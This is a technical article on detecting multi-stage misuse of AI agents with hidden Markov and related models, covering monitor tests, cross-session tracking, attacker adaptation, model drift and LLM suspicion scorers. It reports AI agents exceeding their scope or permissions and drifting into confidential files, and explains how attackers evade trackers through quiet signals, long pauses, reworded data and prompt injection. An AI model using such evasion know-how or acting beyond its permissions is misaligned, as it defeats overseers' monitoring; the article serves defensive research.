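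They tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task to learn each chain:

| Response when the probability of safety falls below 0.9 | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent and let it replan | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent prevented nearly all the unsafe behaviour, but also prevented most of the useful work. Warning it preserved far more of the work. A warning would probably help less against directed misuse, where the person instructing the agent wants the harmful result.

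Wang and Wei also tested the method on simulated driving software that doesn't use a language model. The false alarm rate on safe drives was 0 percent at a threshold of 0.3, but 75 percent at 0.5 and 100 percent at 0.7. A slightly stricter threshold can therefore make a learned chain's early warnings useless.

These tests show that a small number of traces can produce a workable monitor when the states are visible, but formal guarantees take more data. The driving chains needed between 185 and 1,016 traces for 95 percent confidence that the estimated risk was within 0.1 of the true risk. The household chains needed at least 530 traces for a stronger guarantee. Attack stages are harder to learn because someone has to label or infer them. None of the tests included an attacker, and Wang and Wei name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results.

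### Following several sessions

ChainWatch examines one session at a time. To extend it across sessions, the tracker would first need to store a belief for each account or group of linked accounts, as six probabilities and the time of the last update. It would load these when a new session starts.

For R3, the tracker would need more than the stored belief. If an agent reads a password in one session and sends it out in another, the tracker must recognize the password when it reappears. Zavrak links two calls in a session when the start of the earlier response, or one of its first few longer words, appears in the later call's arguments. A tracker could do the same across sessions by storing coded fingerprints of sensitive responses instead of the responses themselves. An attacker could defeat exact fingerprints by having the agent encode or reword the data before the first session ends.

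The tracker also needs a rule for the time between sessions. An attacker may give up during a quiet week, or may continue the attack somewhere the tracker can't see. A continuous-time Markov chain can represent both. It uses a table of rates, Q, with one row and one column per stage. For two different stages i and j, the entry qᵢⱼ is the rate of moving from i to j, here per day. Each diagonal entry qᵢᵢ is minus the sum of the other entries in its row, so every row adds up to zero. The transition probabilities for a gap of Δt days are then

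P(Δt) = exp(QΔt) = I + QΔt + (QΔt)²/2! + (QΔt)³/3! + …

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves the belief unchanged. The same Q works for a gap of an hour or a month, and two gaps of three days have the same effect as one of six.

The earlier three-stage model shows what this does. Suppose the rates are as follows, again made up for illustration:

| From | To ordinary use | To reconnaissance | To exploitation |
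|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Exploitation | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |

The attacker sends the first three signals, closes the session and sends the credential-like signal after a gap. The tracker multiplies the old belief by P(Δt) and then carries out its usual update for the new signal:

| Gap | Belief before the new signal (ordinary use, reconnaissance, exploitation) | Ordinary use after it |
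|---|---|---|
| None | 0.614, 0.364, 0.022 | 0.14 |
| 1 day | 0.649, 0.314, 0.037 | 0.14 |
| 7 days | 0.789, 0.131, 0.081 | 0.16 |
| 30 days | 0.943, 0.010, 0.047 | 0.32 |
| 90 days | 0.985, 0.007, 0.009 | 0.67 |

After a week, the estimated probability of an attack is lower, but the new signal has almost the same effect as before because the model accounts for the chance that the attacker moved on to exploitation during the gap. If the alarm threshold is one half, the attacker would have to wait a little over seven weeks to avoid setting it off. When an honest customer goes on holiday, the estimate now falls over time instead of rising.

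At these rates, the belief is very close to its long-run values of 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007 after 90 days, so a tracker could delete the record then and restart from those values with little loss. Fingerprints may need a different expiry date, since a stolen password stays useful until someone changes it.

Letting the estimated probability of an attack fall over time would be a mistake if the attacker has planted instructions in an agent's memory. Those instructions remain dangerous even if nothing happens for months, so a model with a persistence stage could set the rate of leaving that stage to zero until someone removes them.

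Estimating Q requires recordings of complete campaigns, with a time and a stage for each call and reliable links between sessions. The data should also include long histories of honest users, which are needed to estimate how often ordinary work looks suspicious. The recordings that Kekatos and colleagues examined contain no timestamps, and Zavrak's labels apply to single sessions. Researchers could split existing attack chains over several artificial sessions, but they would have to make up the times between sessions, and the estimated rates would depend on those made-up times.

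## Do attackers move through stages as the model assumes?

Attackers only partly follow the stages the model assumes. They keep to an order when one step needs the result of another, but they also skip, repeat and overlap stages, and sometimes pause for far longer than an HMM predicts. An attacker who knows which signals a tracker uses can also change them. Each problem has remedies, but they require more data, computation or knowledge of the attacker.

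### How long a stage lasts

Under the Markov assumption, the chance of leaving a stage is the same at every step, however long the attacker has been there. In the three-state example, an attacker in reconnaissance stays there with probability 0.85 at each step. The probability that the stage lasts exactly d steps is therefore

P(d) = 0.85ᵈ⁻¹ × 0.15

The length of a stay follows a geometric distribution. The average stay is 1 ÷ 0.15, or 6.7 steps, and only 3.9 percent of stays last more than 20. Under the model, an attacker who has already scouted for 20 steps will on average continue for another 6.7, the same as one who has just begun. The continuous-time chain that covered the gaps between sessions makes the same assumption about stays measured in days.

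Real stages vary much more. Abaid, Sarkar and colleagues (2021), in *All Infections are Not Created Equal*, ran Snort on traffic from 25 machines infected with botnet software, which lets criminals control many machines at once. They sorted the alerts into four stages and measured how many minutes the machines spent repeating each one:

| Stage | Mean | Standard deviation | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
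| Exploit | 1.3 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Download of malicious software | 0.75 | 3.12 | 14 |
| Contact with the attacker's server | 2.7 | 47.1 | 1,437 |
| Outgoing attack | 5.6 | 63.2 | 1,420 |

In a memoryless model, the standard deviation of a stage's length is about the same as the mean. In this data, it was 17 times the mean for contact with the server and 11 times the mean for outgoing attacks. The most common length was under a minute for every stage, but a few lasted nearly a day. Some of those may have been longer, because recording stopped after 24 hours on ten of the machines.

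### How quickly suspicion fades

In the three-state example, the belief in ordinary use was 0.61 after the third signal, and a credential-like signal then lowered it to 0.14. Suppose the attacker sends some quiet signals in between:

| Quiet signals in between | Ordinary use before the credential-like signal | Ordinary use after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
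| 3 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.62 |

Four quiet signals are enough to keep an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 from going off. An agent that reads a few ordinary files between two suspicious steps would produce these signals even if it did not intend to deceive.

The transition probabilities contribute little to this. Even if the model allowed no movement between stages, five quiet signals would raise the belief in ordinary use to 0.97. The effect comes from the emission probabilities, because a quiet signal is nearly twice as likely in ordinary use as in reconnaissance (0.94 against 0.50) and the model treats each one as independent evidence. A better model of stage durations therefore won't preserve suspicion unless it also allows an attacker to look ordinary for a while.

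One way to do this is to add a "paused" stage with the same emission probabilities as ordinary use. Suppose an attacker in reconnaissance pauses with probability 0.10 per step, which lowers the probability of staying in reconnaissance by the same amount, and a paused attacker moves on to exploitation with probability 0.05. After the five quiet signals, the belief in ordinary use is then 0.89 instead of 0.96, and the credential-like signal lowers it to 0.53 instead of 0.62. However, for a customer who has only sent quiet signals, the belief in ordinary use now settles at 0.93 instead of 0.98, so the background suspicion of every customer more than triples, from 0.02 to 0.07.

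### Models with explicit durations

A hidden semi-Markov model replaces the constant chance of leaving a stage with a separate distribution of durations for each stage. *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) defines the model by a table of transition probabilities and a distribution pⱼ(d), the probability that a visit to stage j lasts d steps. The transition probabilities apply only when the process leaves a stage, so the probability of moving from a stage to itself is zero. The duration distribution can have any shape.

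To update the belief, the tracker has to consider when the current stage might have begun. In the version that Yu (2010), in *Hidden semi-Markov models*, describes as the most popular, the forward calculation is

αₜ(j) = Σ_d sₜ₋d(j) pⱼ(d) bⱼ(oₜ₋d₊₁) × … × bⱼ(oₜ)

Here αₜ(j) is the joint probability of the signals up to step t and of stage j ending at step t. The term sₜ₋d(j) is the joint probability of the signals up to step t − d and of stage j beginning at the next step. The sum covers every possible duration d. For live use, the tracker must also include visits that haven't ended. It can do this by replacing pⱼ(d) with the probability that a visit to stage j lasts at least d steps.

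This takes more computation. According to Yu, the work per signal grows with M² + MD + MD², where M is the number of stages and D is the longest allowed duration, although a faster method reduces this to M² + MD. With three stages and a limit of 100 steps, these are 30,309 and 309, compared with 9 for an ordinary HMM. The faster method needs little computation for one user. But if each step is a minute and a stage can last a week, D is 10,080 and the faster method's figure rises to about 30,000 per step, which becomes a large total over millions of accounts.

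The bigger obstacle is a shortage of data. A complete attack gives only one duration for each visit to a stage, so a defender with ten recorded attacks may have only ten durations from which to estimate a stage's whole distribution. Assuming a standard family of distributions leaves only one or two parameters to estimate per stage, but ten examples are unlikely to include the rare long pauses.

An approximation that needs less computation splits a stage into a fast and a slow state with the same emission probabilities. For example, if 90 percent of visits to reconnaissance are fast and last 4 steps on average, and the rest are slow and last about 31, the overall average is still 6.7 steps. But the chance of a visit lasting more than 60 steps rises from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 73. An attacker who has scouted for 20 steps is probably in the slow state and will stay in reconnaissance for another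 29 steps on average. The forward and Viterbi algorithms work on this model unchanged.

### Longer memory and slow scores

The Markov assumption also leaves out the route an attacker took. Abaid and colleagues give the example of a botnet that downloads a program, contacts its server, downloads a second program and then attacks. A first-order model uses only the latest stage, so it can't distinguish the first download from the second. A higher-order model uses the last m stages.

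The table of transition probabilities grows exponentially with the model's order. Abaid and colleagues built models of up to order nine for their four stages. An order-nine model has 4⁹, or 262,144, possible histories, each with its own transition probabilities, and most of these histories will never occur in the recordings of 25 machines. Neural networks such as the LSTM that Wang and Stadler tested avoid this table, but they need far more labelled attacks than most defenders have.

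A slow cumulative score does not use stages. The monitor adds points for each suspicious signal and lets the total fall gradually. The logarithm of a signal's likelihood ratio is a suitable number of points. In the example, a probe is 9 times as likely in reconnaissance as in ordinary use, which gives 2.2 points, and a credential-like signal is 40 times as likely in exploitation, which gives 3.7. Two probes and a credential-like signal add 8.1 points in total, however many quiet signals separate them.

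If nothing reduces the total, busy customers soon look like attackers. In ordinary use, 5 percent of signals are probe-like and 1 percent are credential-like, so an honest customer collects an average of 0.147 points per signal and passes 8.1 after about 55 signals. The monitor can offset this by subtracting 0.147 points for every signal. Quiet signals then reduce suspicion, but at about a quarter of the rate in the HMM, where each one removes 0.63 points of evidence for reconnaissance. The drawback of this slower decay is that an honest customer's score fluctuates and will eventually cross any fixed threshold by chance. The score also ignores order, so a password request adds the same amount whether it comes before or after two probes.

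### Skipped, repeated and parallel stages

Attack templates usually allow only some moves between stages. Abaid and colleagues instead allowed every stage to lead to every other, because the order of stages varied considerably between types of malware.

Their transition table shows how far real infections depart from a fixed sequence of stages. When a machine left the exploit stage, the next alert came from an outgoing attack 80 percent of the time and from a download only 9 percent of the time. Snort may have missed the steps in between, but a tracker that depends on Snort would miss them too. Later, the machines mostly alternated between contacting the server and attacking. When a machine left either of these stages, it moved to the other about 99 percent of the time.

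Abaid and colleagues predicted 98 percent of the spam and port-scanning attacks before they occurred. The alternation must have made this easier, since contact with the server is almost always followed by an attack. All 25 machines were infected, so the figure doesn't measure how often the method would warn about a clean machine.

Allowing every transition solves the problem of skipped and repeated stages, but it loses some of the benefit of tracking stages, since an unusual order is no longer strong evidence against an attack. It also doesn't help with parallel work, because an HMM is in one stage at a time and can't represent an attacker who is scanning one machine while copying data from another. Giving every combination of stages its own state would take 36 states for two parallel efforts with six stages each, and 216 for three. Using a separate tracker for each target machine is simpler,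 but something then has to connect the trackers.

*Improving the quality of alerts and predicting intruder's next goal* (Yu and Frincke, 2007) replaces the sequence of stages with a list of what each action requires and provides, in a model called a hidden coloured Petri net. In one example, the intruder copies a file, changes its permissions, creates another file and sends an email that needs the results of the earlier steps. The permissions can change only after the copy, but the intruder can create the other file at any point before the email. The steps can therefore happen in three orders, which would take three strict templates to cover.

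The tracker keeps a probability for each resource the intruder might control. It multiplies the probabilities of the resources an action requires to get the probability that the action is possible. For example, if sending an email requires two resources, which the intruder has with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, the email is possible with probability 0.45. When an alert arrives, the tracker weights each possible action by how likely it was to cause that alert, then updates the probabilities of the resources that the action provides.

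The model can handle parallel work because it allows an intruder to control any number of resources at once. It can also recover missed steps, since strong evidence that the permissions changed implies that the copy happened, even if no alert recorded it. Yu and Frincke suggest giving every resource a starting probability of 0.01 to 0.05 to allow for intruders who got in by an unknown route, such as tricking an employee.

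They acknowledge that someone has to know the requirements of each action beforehand, and that the model works poorly if those requirements are wrong. They also acknowledge assuming that intruders don't cooperate, which fails when one person controls several accounts. For an AI agent, many requirements would be easy to list. For example, a tool call that uses a password needs the password. But harmless work has the same requirements, so meeting them is weak evidence of an attack.

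### Attacks with no template

If a new attack matches none of the tracker's templates, its signals should have a low likelihood under all of them. A defender could treat this as a sign of something new, as long as one template describes ordinary use.

In its simplest form, this method uses only the template for ordinary use. *Effective Anomaly Detection Using Hidden-Semi Markov Model* explains the reasoning: the detector learns normal behaviour and assumes that any attack will differ from it. The same paper notes that such detectors sometimes mistake normal users for attackers. The example's emission probabilities show how this can happen. The last column gives the natural logarithm of the likelihood, and values closer to zero mean a better fit:

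| 100 signals from | Quiet | Probe-like | Credential-like | Fit to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical customer | 94 | 5 | 1 | −25.4 |
| An honest security auditor | 75 | 20 | 5 | −87.6 |
| A new attack made of unremarkable steps | 100 | 0 | 0 | −6.2 |

The auditor fits the model worst, and the attack fits it better than the typical customer does. Low likelihood identifies unusual behaviour, which may be harmless. Adding attack templates wouldn't clear the auditor either, because the auditor's many probes would match the reconnaissance stage in one of them.

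A tracker may also lose the evidence that a technique is new before the HMM receives it. For example, the system of Shawly and colleagues has only 12 symbols, so an entirely new technique would either trigger no alert or get an existing symbol and look familiar. A novelty test therefore works better on detailed observations, but these require more training data and also make honest behaviour look more varied.

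### Do AI-assisted attacks keep the familiar order?

The largest published collection of cases comes from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the activity to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and recorded 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques.

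Most of the activity came from the early part of an attack. Malware development appeared in 67 percent of accounts, while only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used the AI model for lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). Lateral movement, privilege escalation, exfiltration and impact together made up 8.7 percent of all observations.

A provider's tracker would therefore have little chance to follow most of these accounts to the end of a template. Some attackers may have given up, and others may have carried out the later stages without Claude. In the second half of the year, activity shifted somewhat towards work inside networks, with more automated data theft, more searching for user accounts and less tool building.

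Defence evasion, such as disguising malicious code or disabling security software, was the most common tactic, appearing in 84.4 percent of accounts. It doesn't fit a sequence because an attacker may need it before, during and after a break-in. Treating it as one stage between two others would create false moves forward and backward between stages.

Guru and colleagues count techniques without reporting their order or timing, so we can't estimate transition probabilities from their data. The data suggest that counting stages is a poor way to rank attackers. The spies in the 2025 campaign used 30 techniques across 13 tactics and received the maximum risk score of 100, yet several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27.

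According to Guru and colleagues, the campaign stood out because an agent chained the techniques on its own. ATT&CK has no entry for such chaining. A model of sequences might detect it where a list of techniques can't, but nobody has tested this on the banned accounts. Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a high score, partly because the scoring gives it one of the highest weights.

A single intrusion with a detailed timeline gives a better view of order and pace. In Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, the security company Sysdig describes an attack on 10 May 2026 that began with a known flaw in marimo, a tool for writing and running code in a browser:

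| Time (UTC) | What the attacker did |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Connected to the vulnerable marimo notebook |
| 18:24:14 | Began collecting passwords and keys |
| About 18:38 | Ended the session |
| 19:26:31 | Used a stolen key to enter the victim's cloud account |
| 19:26:52 | Began retrieving a login key stored there |
| 19:30:30 | Logged in to a second server with that key |
| 19:31:40 | Searched the server for more passwords |
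| 19:32:01 | Copied the first database table |
| 19:32:23 | Copied several more tables |

Clark concludes that an AI agent directed the work after the break-in. The evidence is indirect but fairly strong. The commands included a stray note in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do", reused passwords from earlier output within seconds, and requested a table that nothing on the server had revealed.

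Dependencies between the steps forced much of the order. The attacker needed the cloud key to get the login key, the login key to reach the second server, and a password from that server to open the database. Yu and Frincke's approach would fit this chain well. A template that only moves forward would fit less well, because an attacker can repeat part of the sequence on each new machine, as this one did by searching for passwords again after moving to the second server.

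The attack's pace was uneven. Clark's summary gives its length as under an hour, but the timeline covers about 69 minutes, including a 48-minute pause. The work on the second server took 113 seconds, over eight sessions from six network addresses. If a tracker took one step per minute, with the example's 0.85 probability of staying in the same stage, a pause that long would have a probability of about 1 in 2,400. The login, the search for passwords and the theft would all fall within two or three steps, so a model that forbids jumps couldn't move through the stages fast enough.

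A tracker that takes one step per event avoids both problems, but it ignores time unless the observation includes it. The attacker also made the events harder to group. In the cloud account, 12 requests arrived within 22 seconds from 11 addresses, so a tracker that kept a separate history for each address would have had almost no events to link together.

Clark also argues that agents weaken detection based on known attackers' habits. A prepared script runs the same commands in the same order, with the same mistakes, on every target, while an agent writes new commands for each one. In an HMM, emission probabilities learned from exact commands would therefore go out of date quickly. Observations defined by a command's purpose, such as reading a password file or copying a database, should stay useful for longer. This is only one case, and Sysdig sells tools that detect this kind of behaviour,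 but the argument follows from how agents work.

### When the attacker reacts to the detector

An HMM learns its emission probabilities from past attackers, who may have had no reason to hide from it. An attacker who knows the detector can act differently. Suppose the attacker in the example obtains the same information without producing either probe-like signal, so the tracker receives three quiet signals and then the credential-like one. The tracker then assigns ordinary use a probability of 0.79 instead of 0.14. Researchers showed in the early 2000s that attackers could evade detectors on individual machines by adapting to what those detectors had learned.

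Timing can change in the same way. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) points out that such models usually assume a naive attacker whose statistics never change. A strategic attacker may delay or suppress activity when monitoring is likely to be most intense. Retraining the HMM on recent attacks helps until attackers change again, and it can use only detected attacks.

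Game theory treats the attacker's behaviour as a choice that depends on the defence. Take a defender choosing between two detection rules, with made-up success rates for the attacker:

| | Noisy attack | Quiet attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A, which looks for bursts of probes | 10% succeed | 70% succeed |
| Rule B, which looks for unusual access to data | 30% succeed | 40% succeed |

Attackers do better by being quiet under either rule, and rule B is better against quiet attacks, although rule A looks much better if past attackers were all noisy. Rule B and quiet attacks form an equilibrium, so neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. The defender should expect 40 percent of attacks to succeed, not the 10 percent estimated from the old records.

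In more realistic games, the defender can't observe the attacker's stage and has to act on a belief about it. *CyGATE* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) models a defender who decides which software flaws to repair first. The defender holds a probability for each stage of the kill chain and updates it with each new observation, much as an HMM does. The attacker also holds beliefs about which flaws remain open and how likely detection is. The attacker is rewarded for capturing valuable machines and penalized for each action and for being detected. When detection seems likely, a quieter action may become the better choice, which changes the signals the defender uses to infer the stage.

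The best defence also depends on what the attacker knows. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compares an attacker who knows the defender's full strategy, one who knows nothing about it, and one who knows how likely each of the defender's actions is. Assuming full knowledge is the cautious choice for a company that publishes its detection methods. If an AI provider keeps its methods secret, the attacker who knows the probabilities may be more realistic, because attackers can learn from which of their accounts the provider bans.

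Simulated games suggest that defences work better when they plan for attackers to adapt. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) tested several strategies for deciding when to block traffic, using an attacker who adapted to the defence. Fixed strategies got worse over time, while strategies learned through repeated play improved. Blocking at any alert cut off the most legitimate users, and a Snort-based rule blocked too little to stop the intrusion. The learned strategy blocked the most attack traffic and affected only slightly more legitimate users than the Snort-based rule did. These results come from a simulator and a virtual copy of a network, because testing on the real network would have been unsafe.

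Such games need assumptions that a defender can rarely check, such as what an attacker values and what each action costs them. They also tend to simplify detection, often by giving it a fixed probability. *CyGym* (2025) criticizes this because an attacker can be less aggressive to be harder to detect. A stage tracker could replace the fixed probability, since its belief changes with the attacker's actions, but this makes the game harder to solve.

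Attackers' adaptation also affects how researchers should test trackers. Researchers usually compare defences by replaying recorded attacks against each one, but a recorded attack can't change in response to a new defence. *COHORT* (2026), which tests defences by replaying scripted attacks on a virtual network, states that its results don't extend to attackers who observe the defence and change their plans.

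Replay can even rank defences in the wrong order, as in the example with rules A and B. The two rules perform equally well if quiet attacks make up 40 percent of all attacks, and rule B performs better if they make up more.

All the network tests of HMMs described earlier used recorded, scripted or generated attacks, which did not respond to the tracker. An HMM that scored higher than another method in those tests could therefore score lower than that method once attackers learn how the HMM works.

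## What changes when the observed agent is a language model?

A stage tracker's probabilities go out of date faster for AI agents than for networks, even if attackers change nothing, because providers replace the model and customers rewrite its instructions. The tracker can also easily count the same evidence several times. Much of the activity that would look like reconnaissance on a network is routine work for an agent, and some agents cause harm that nobody planned.

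### Emission probabilities that go out of date

An emission probability depends on the agent as well as the stage. In the three-stage model, probes make up 45 percent of signals in reconnaissance and 5 percent in ordinary use, a ratio of nine. Suppose a new model version checks its tools more often, and the rate in ordinary use rises to 15 percent. A probe is then only three times as likely in reconnaissance as in ordinary use. If we ignore transitions and start with a 1 percent probability of reconnaissance, three independent probes should raise it to 21 percent. A tracker that still uses the old ratio would report 88 percent. A new system prompt or an extra tool could have the same effect.

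Such changes can happen without notice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so a defender should test on a schedule as well as after announced releases.

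A simple drift test sends the same requests to two consecutive versions and counts how often the outcome changes. *RADE* (2026) defines this as

D = P(gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x))

where gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a human or authorizing an action. A change may be an improvement, so the test only picks out requests for inspection. It misses changes within an outcome. An agent that still completes every task but now lists all its tools first would have a D of zero, although its signals have changed. For a stage tracker, the defender should also compare how often each signal occurs.

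D means little without a null test, which runs the same version twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which two runs of the same GPT version disagreed 2.8 percent of the time for one version and 7.0 percent for another. A D of 5 percent would be a real change for a model with the 2.8 percent rate, but not for one with the 7.0 percent rate.

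*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much an agent's tool calls vary between runs of the same task. The study ran six models from 2024 and 2025 on 19 office-style tasks, ten times each, with simulated tools that always gave the same output for the same input. The order of tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, where 1 means identical, while the arguments passed to the tools had a similarity of 0.69. Observations based on which tools an agent calls should therefore be more stable than those based on the exact text of the calls. Vague requests lowered the similarity of the arguments to 0.52, so the observations may also shift when customers phrase their requests differently.

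When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two calls 60 percent of the time. This complicates tracking with a model that starts with a reconnaissance stage, though the runs were short, averaging only about three calls even on the hard tasks.

An HMM can represent variation between runs through its emission probabilities, but estimating those probabilities takes many runs. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking test at the UK AI Security Institute. At that rate, a drift test would miss the behaviour about half the time with three runs and about 10 percent of the time with ten.

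*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a strict recalibration procedure for a monitor that compares an agent's reasoning with a baseline. When the provider releases a new model version, the company using the agent suspends it, discards the baseline and the stored production data, builds a new baseline in a validation run, and reinstates the agent only if it passes. This could work for a company with a few agents of its own. A provider with millions of users could instead recalibrate the monitor on test tasks before the release.

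The probabilities for ordinary use are the easiest to update because almost all live traffic comes from honest users. The attack stages are harder because nobody has yet seen real attackers use the new version, so the defender has to rerun known attacks with it in a test environment. If the new version also probes more during attacks, updating only the ordinary-use row gives the wrong ratio. In the example, if its probing rate during reconnaissance rises from 45 to 60 percent, the ratio should be four, not three.

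### Actions that share one context

An HMM assumes that only the current stage affects each observation, but an agent's next action depends on its whole context, including the user's request, earlier tool results and its own mistakes. For example, one missing file can lead a benign agent to search five folders, which gives the tracker five probe-like signals with the same cause.

Suppose that after sending a probe, an honest agent sends another 50 percent of the time, and an agent in reconnaissance does so 60 percent of the time. The first probe is still nine times as likely in reconnaissance, but each further probe is only 1.2 times as likely. Three probes in a row then raise the probability of reconnaissance from 1 percent to 12 percent, rather than to the 88 percent that would result if every probe were nine times as likely.

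An HMM can include this dependence if its emission probabilities also depend on the previous observation, written bⱼ(oₜ | oₜ₋₁). The forward algorithm works as before, but with 12 symbols, each stage needs 132 free emission probabilities instead of 11. A smaller version depends only on whether the last call failed and needs 22 per stage. Neither version captures the effect of an instruction from fifty calls ago that is still in the context.

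The dependence can also extend across sessions. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents exceeded their permissions over four runs of each task. On tasks where this happened at least once, it happened in about 83 to 86 percent of runs. The figure would be 34 percent if every run of every task had an independent 20 percent chance of it, so the behaviour clusters in particular tasks.

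A tracker that carries its estimate from one session to the next can count the same evidence more than once. If an honest customer runs the same job every night, the agent might send the same suspicious signal each time. If the tracker treats these signals as independent, its estimated probability of misuse will reach 88 percent on the third night. It should count repeated runs of one job as a single piece of evidence and update only on what differs from earlier runs.

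### Suspicion scores from another language model

In many monitors, the signal is a suspicion score from a second language model that reads the agent's transcript. If this scorer rereads the whole transcript after every call, one suspicious line near the beginning can raise every later score.

Suppose a high score is nine times as likely in reconnaissance as in ordinary use, and reconnaissance starts with a probability of 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. Three independent high scores multiply the odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. The odds become 729 to 99, a probability of 88 percent. If all three scores come from the same line and the scorer adds no random error, the evidence counts only once, and the odds are 9 to 99, a probability of 8 percent.

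Harmless text causes the opposite error. A quiet signal is about half as likely in reconnaissance as in ordinary use, so ten readings of one harmless passage would divide the odds of reconnaissance by about 550. An attacker could exploit this by starting each session with a long stretch of harmless work.

The best correction is to count only what each new call adds. Let Lₜ be the likelihood ratio for the whole transcript up to call t, meaning how many times likelier the transcript is in reconnaissance than in ordinary use. The evidence from call t alone is then

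Lₜ ÷ Lₜ₋₁

If the scorer gives ratios of 9, 9 and 9 for three successive calls, the new evidence is 9, 1 and 1. If a fourth call raises the ratio to 360, that call adds a factor of 40, and the probability of reconnaissance becomes 78 percent. Earlier text still affects how the scorer interprets the new call, as it should, but the tracker doesn't count it again. This method needs a calibrated scorer. To convert a score of 8 out of 10 into a likelihood ratio, someone has to measure how often that score occurs in honest sessions and in attacks.

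A simpler correction asks the scorer to name the passage behind each high score, and the tracker then counts each passage once. If the scorer can't do this reliably, the defender can estimate the correlation ρ between repeated scores and replace the number of readings n with an effective number:

n_eff = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The combined likelihood ratio is then 9 raised to the power n_eff. For three high scores, this gives:

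| Correlation between scores | Effective number of readings | Probability of reconnaissance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 21% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 11% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 8% |

The formula is exact if the scores follow normal distributions with equal variances and correlations, and an approximation otherwise. The defender has to measure the correlation within each stage. Scores also correlate across all sessions because attacks score high and honest work scores low, and removing that correlation would discard evidence.

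Using three different models as scorers reduces random reading errors, so three high scores are somewhat stronger evidence than one. They are weaker evidence than three independent observations, because all three models read the same line.

The scorer can also change over time. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used GPT-4o to evaluate agents that adapt themselves. A measure called coupling averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, although the procedure and dated model name were the same. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced model update. The zeros could also come from a technical fault, and this is only one case. A defender can check for both problems by regularly rescoring a fixed set of old transcripts.

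### Ordinary work that looks like reconnaissance

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a website online. The agent lists its tools, reads a configuration file, fails to log in to the hosting service, finds another key in the project's settings and uploads the files to an outside server. On a network, the same steps could be reconnaissance, credential theft and exfiltration.

Many of these signals are therefore weak evidence, including the requests for a tool list that ChainWatch counts as reconnaissance. If 45 percent of attacks and 40 percent of honest sessions include such a request, it is only 1.125 times as likely in an attack as in an honest session. Even three independent signals this weak would raise the probability of an attack from 1 percent to 1.4 percent.

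More specific observations can recover some of the difference:

| What the agent does | Harmless reason | More suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Lists its tools | It has to choose one | It examines tools that have nothing to do with the task |
| Reads configuration files | It needs a server name or a setting | It later sends a password from the file elsewhere |
| Tries another way after an error | The first attempt had a typo | The new attempt uses someone else's credentials |
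| Opens more files than requested | It is looking for background | The files become steadily more sensitive |

Most observations in the last column require knowing what the user asked for. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies software that checks an agent's actions before they run. It proposes measuring how far each action is from the user's original request by converting both to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the lists. A proxy between the agent and its tools doesn't receive the request unless the application passes it on.

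This measure would work differently in each of the three cases of misuse. In directed misuse, the attacker writes the request, so the agent's actions may match it closely throughout. The distance is then of little use for detection, and the tracker has to rely on the content and order of the steps. In hijacking, an honest user wrote the request, so a sudden mismatch is good evidence that the agent has been hijacked.

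When an agent causes harm without an attacker, the mismatch may grow slowly. In one of Errico's examples, each of the agent's steps follows plausibly from the one before. A user asks for help preparing for a client meeting. The agent looks up the client, searches related emails, finds a mention of a competitor's prices, looks up the competitor and ends up opening confidential strategy documents.

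### Why the moment of hijacking is hidden

Errico divides attacks on agents into four stages:

1. Injection: the attacker puts instructions into text that the agent will process.
2. Hijacking: the model takes them for legitimate instructions and changes its plan.
3. Execution: the agent calls tools with parameters that the attacker chose.
4. Impact: the calls have effects on outside systems, such as a data leak or a payment.

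Errico calls the second stage unobservable because the model's reasoning is opaque. A model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, and no event marks when it starts following text it should treat as data. A break-in on a network host often starts a new program or login that monitoring software can record. When an agent is hijacked, the same program keeps running under the same account with the same permissions. The first visible sign is a later tool call, which may look normal.

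Errico places injection inside the model's reasoning as well, but a proxy that records tool results would have a copy of any planted text that arrived through a tool. The proxy might not flag the text as an attack, and it couldn't determine whether the model had followed the planted instruction. If the attacker plants the instruction in the agent's memory, it affects later sessions, so the first visible sign can come long after the injection.

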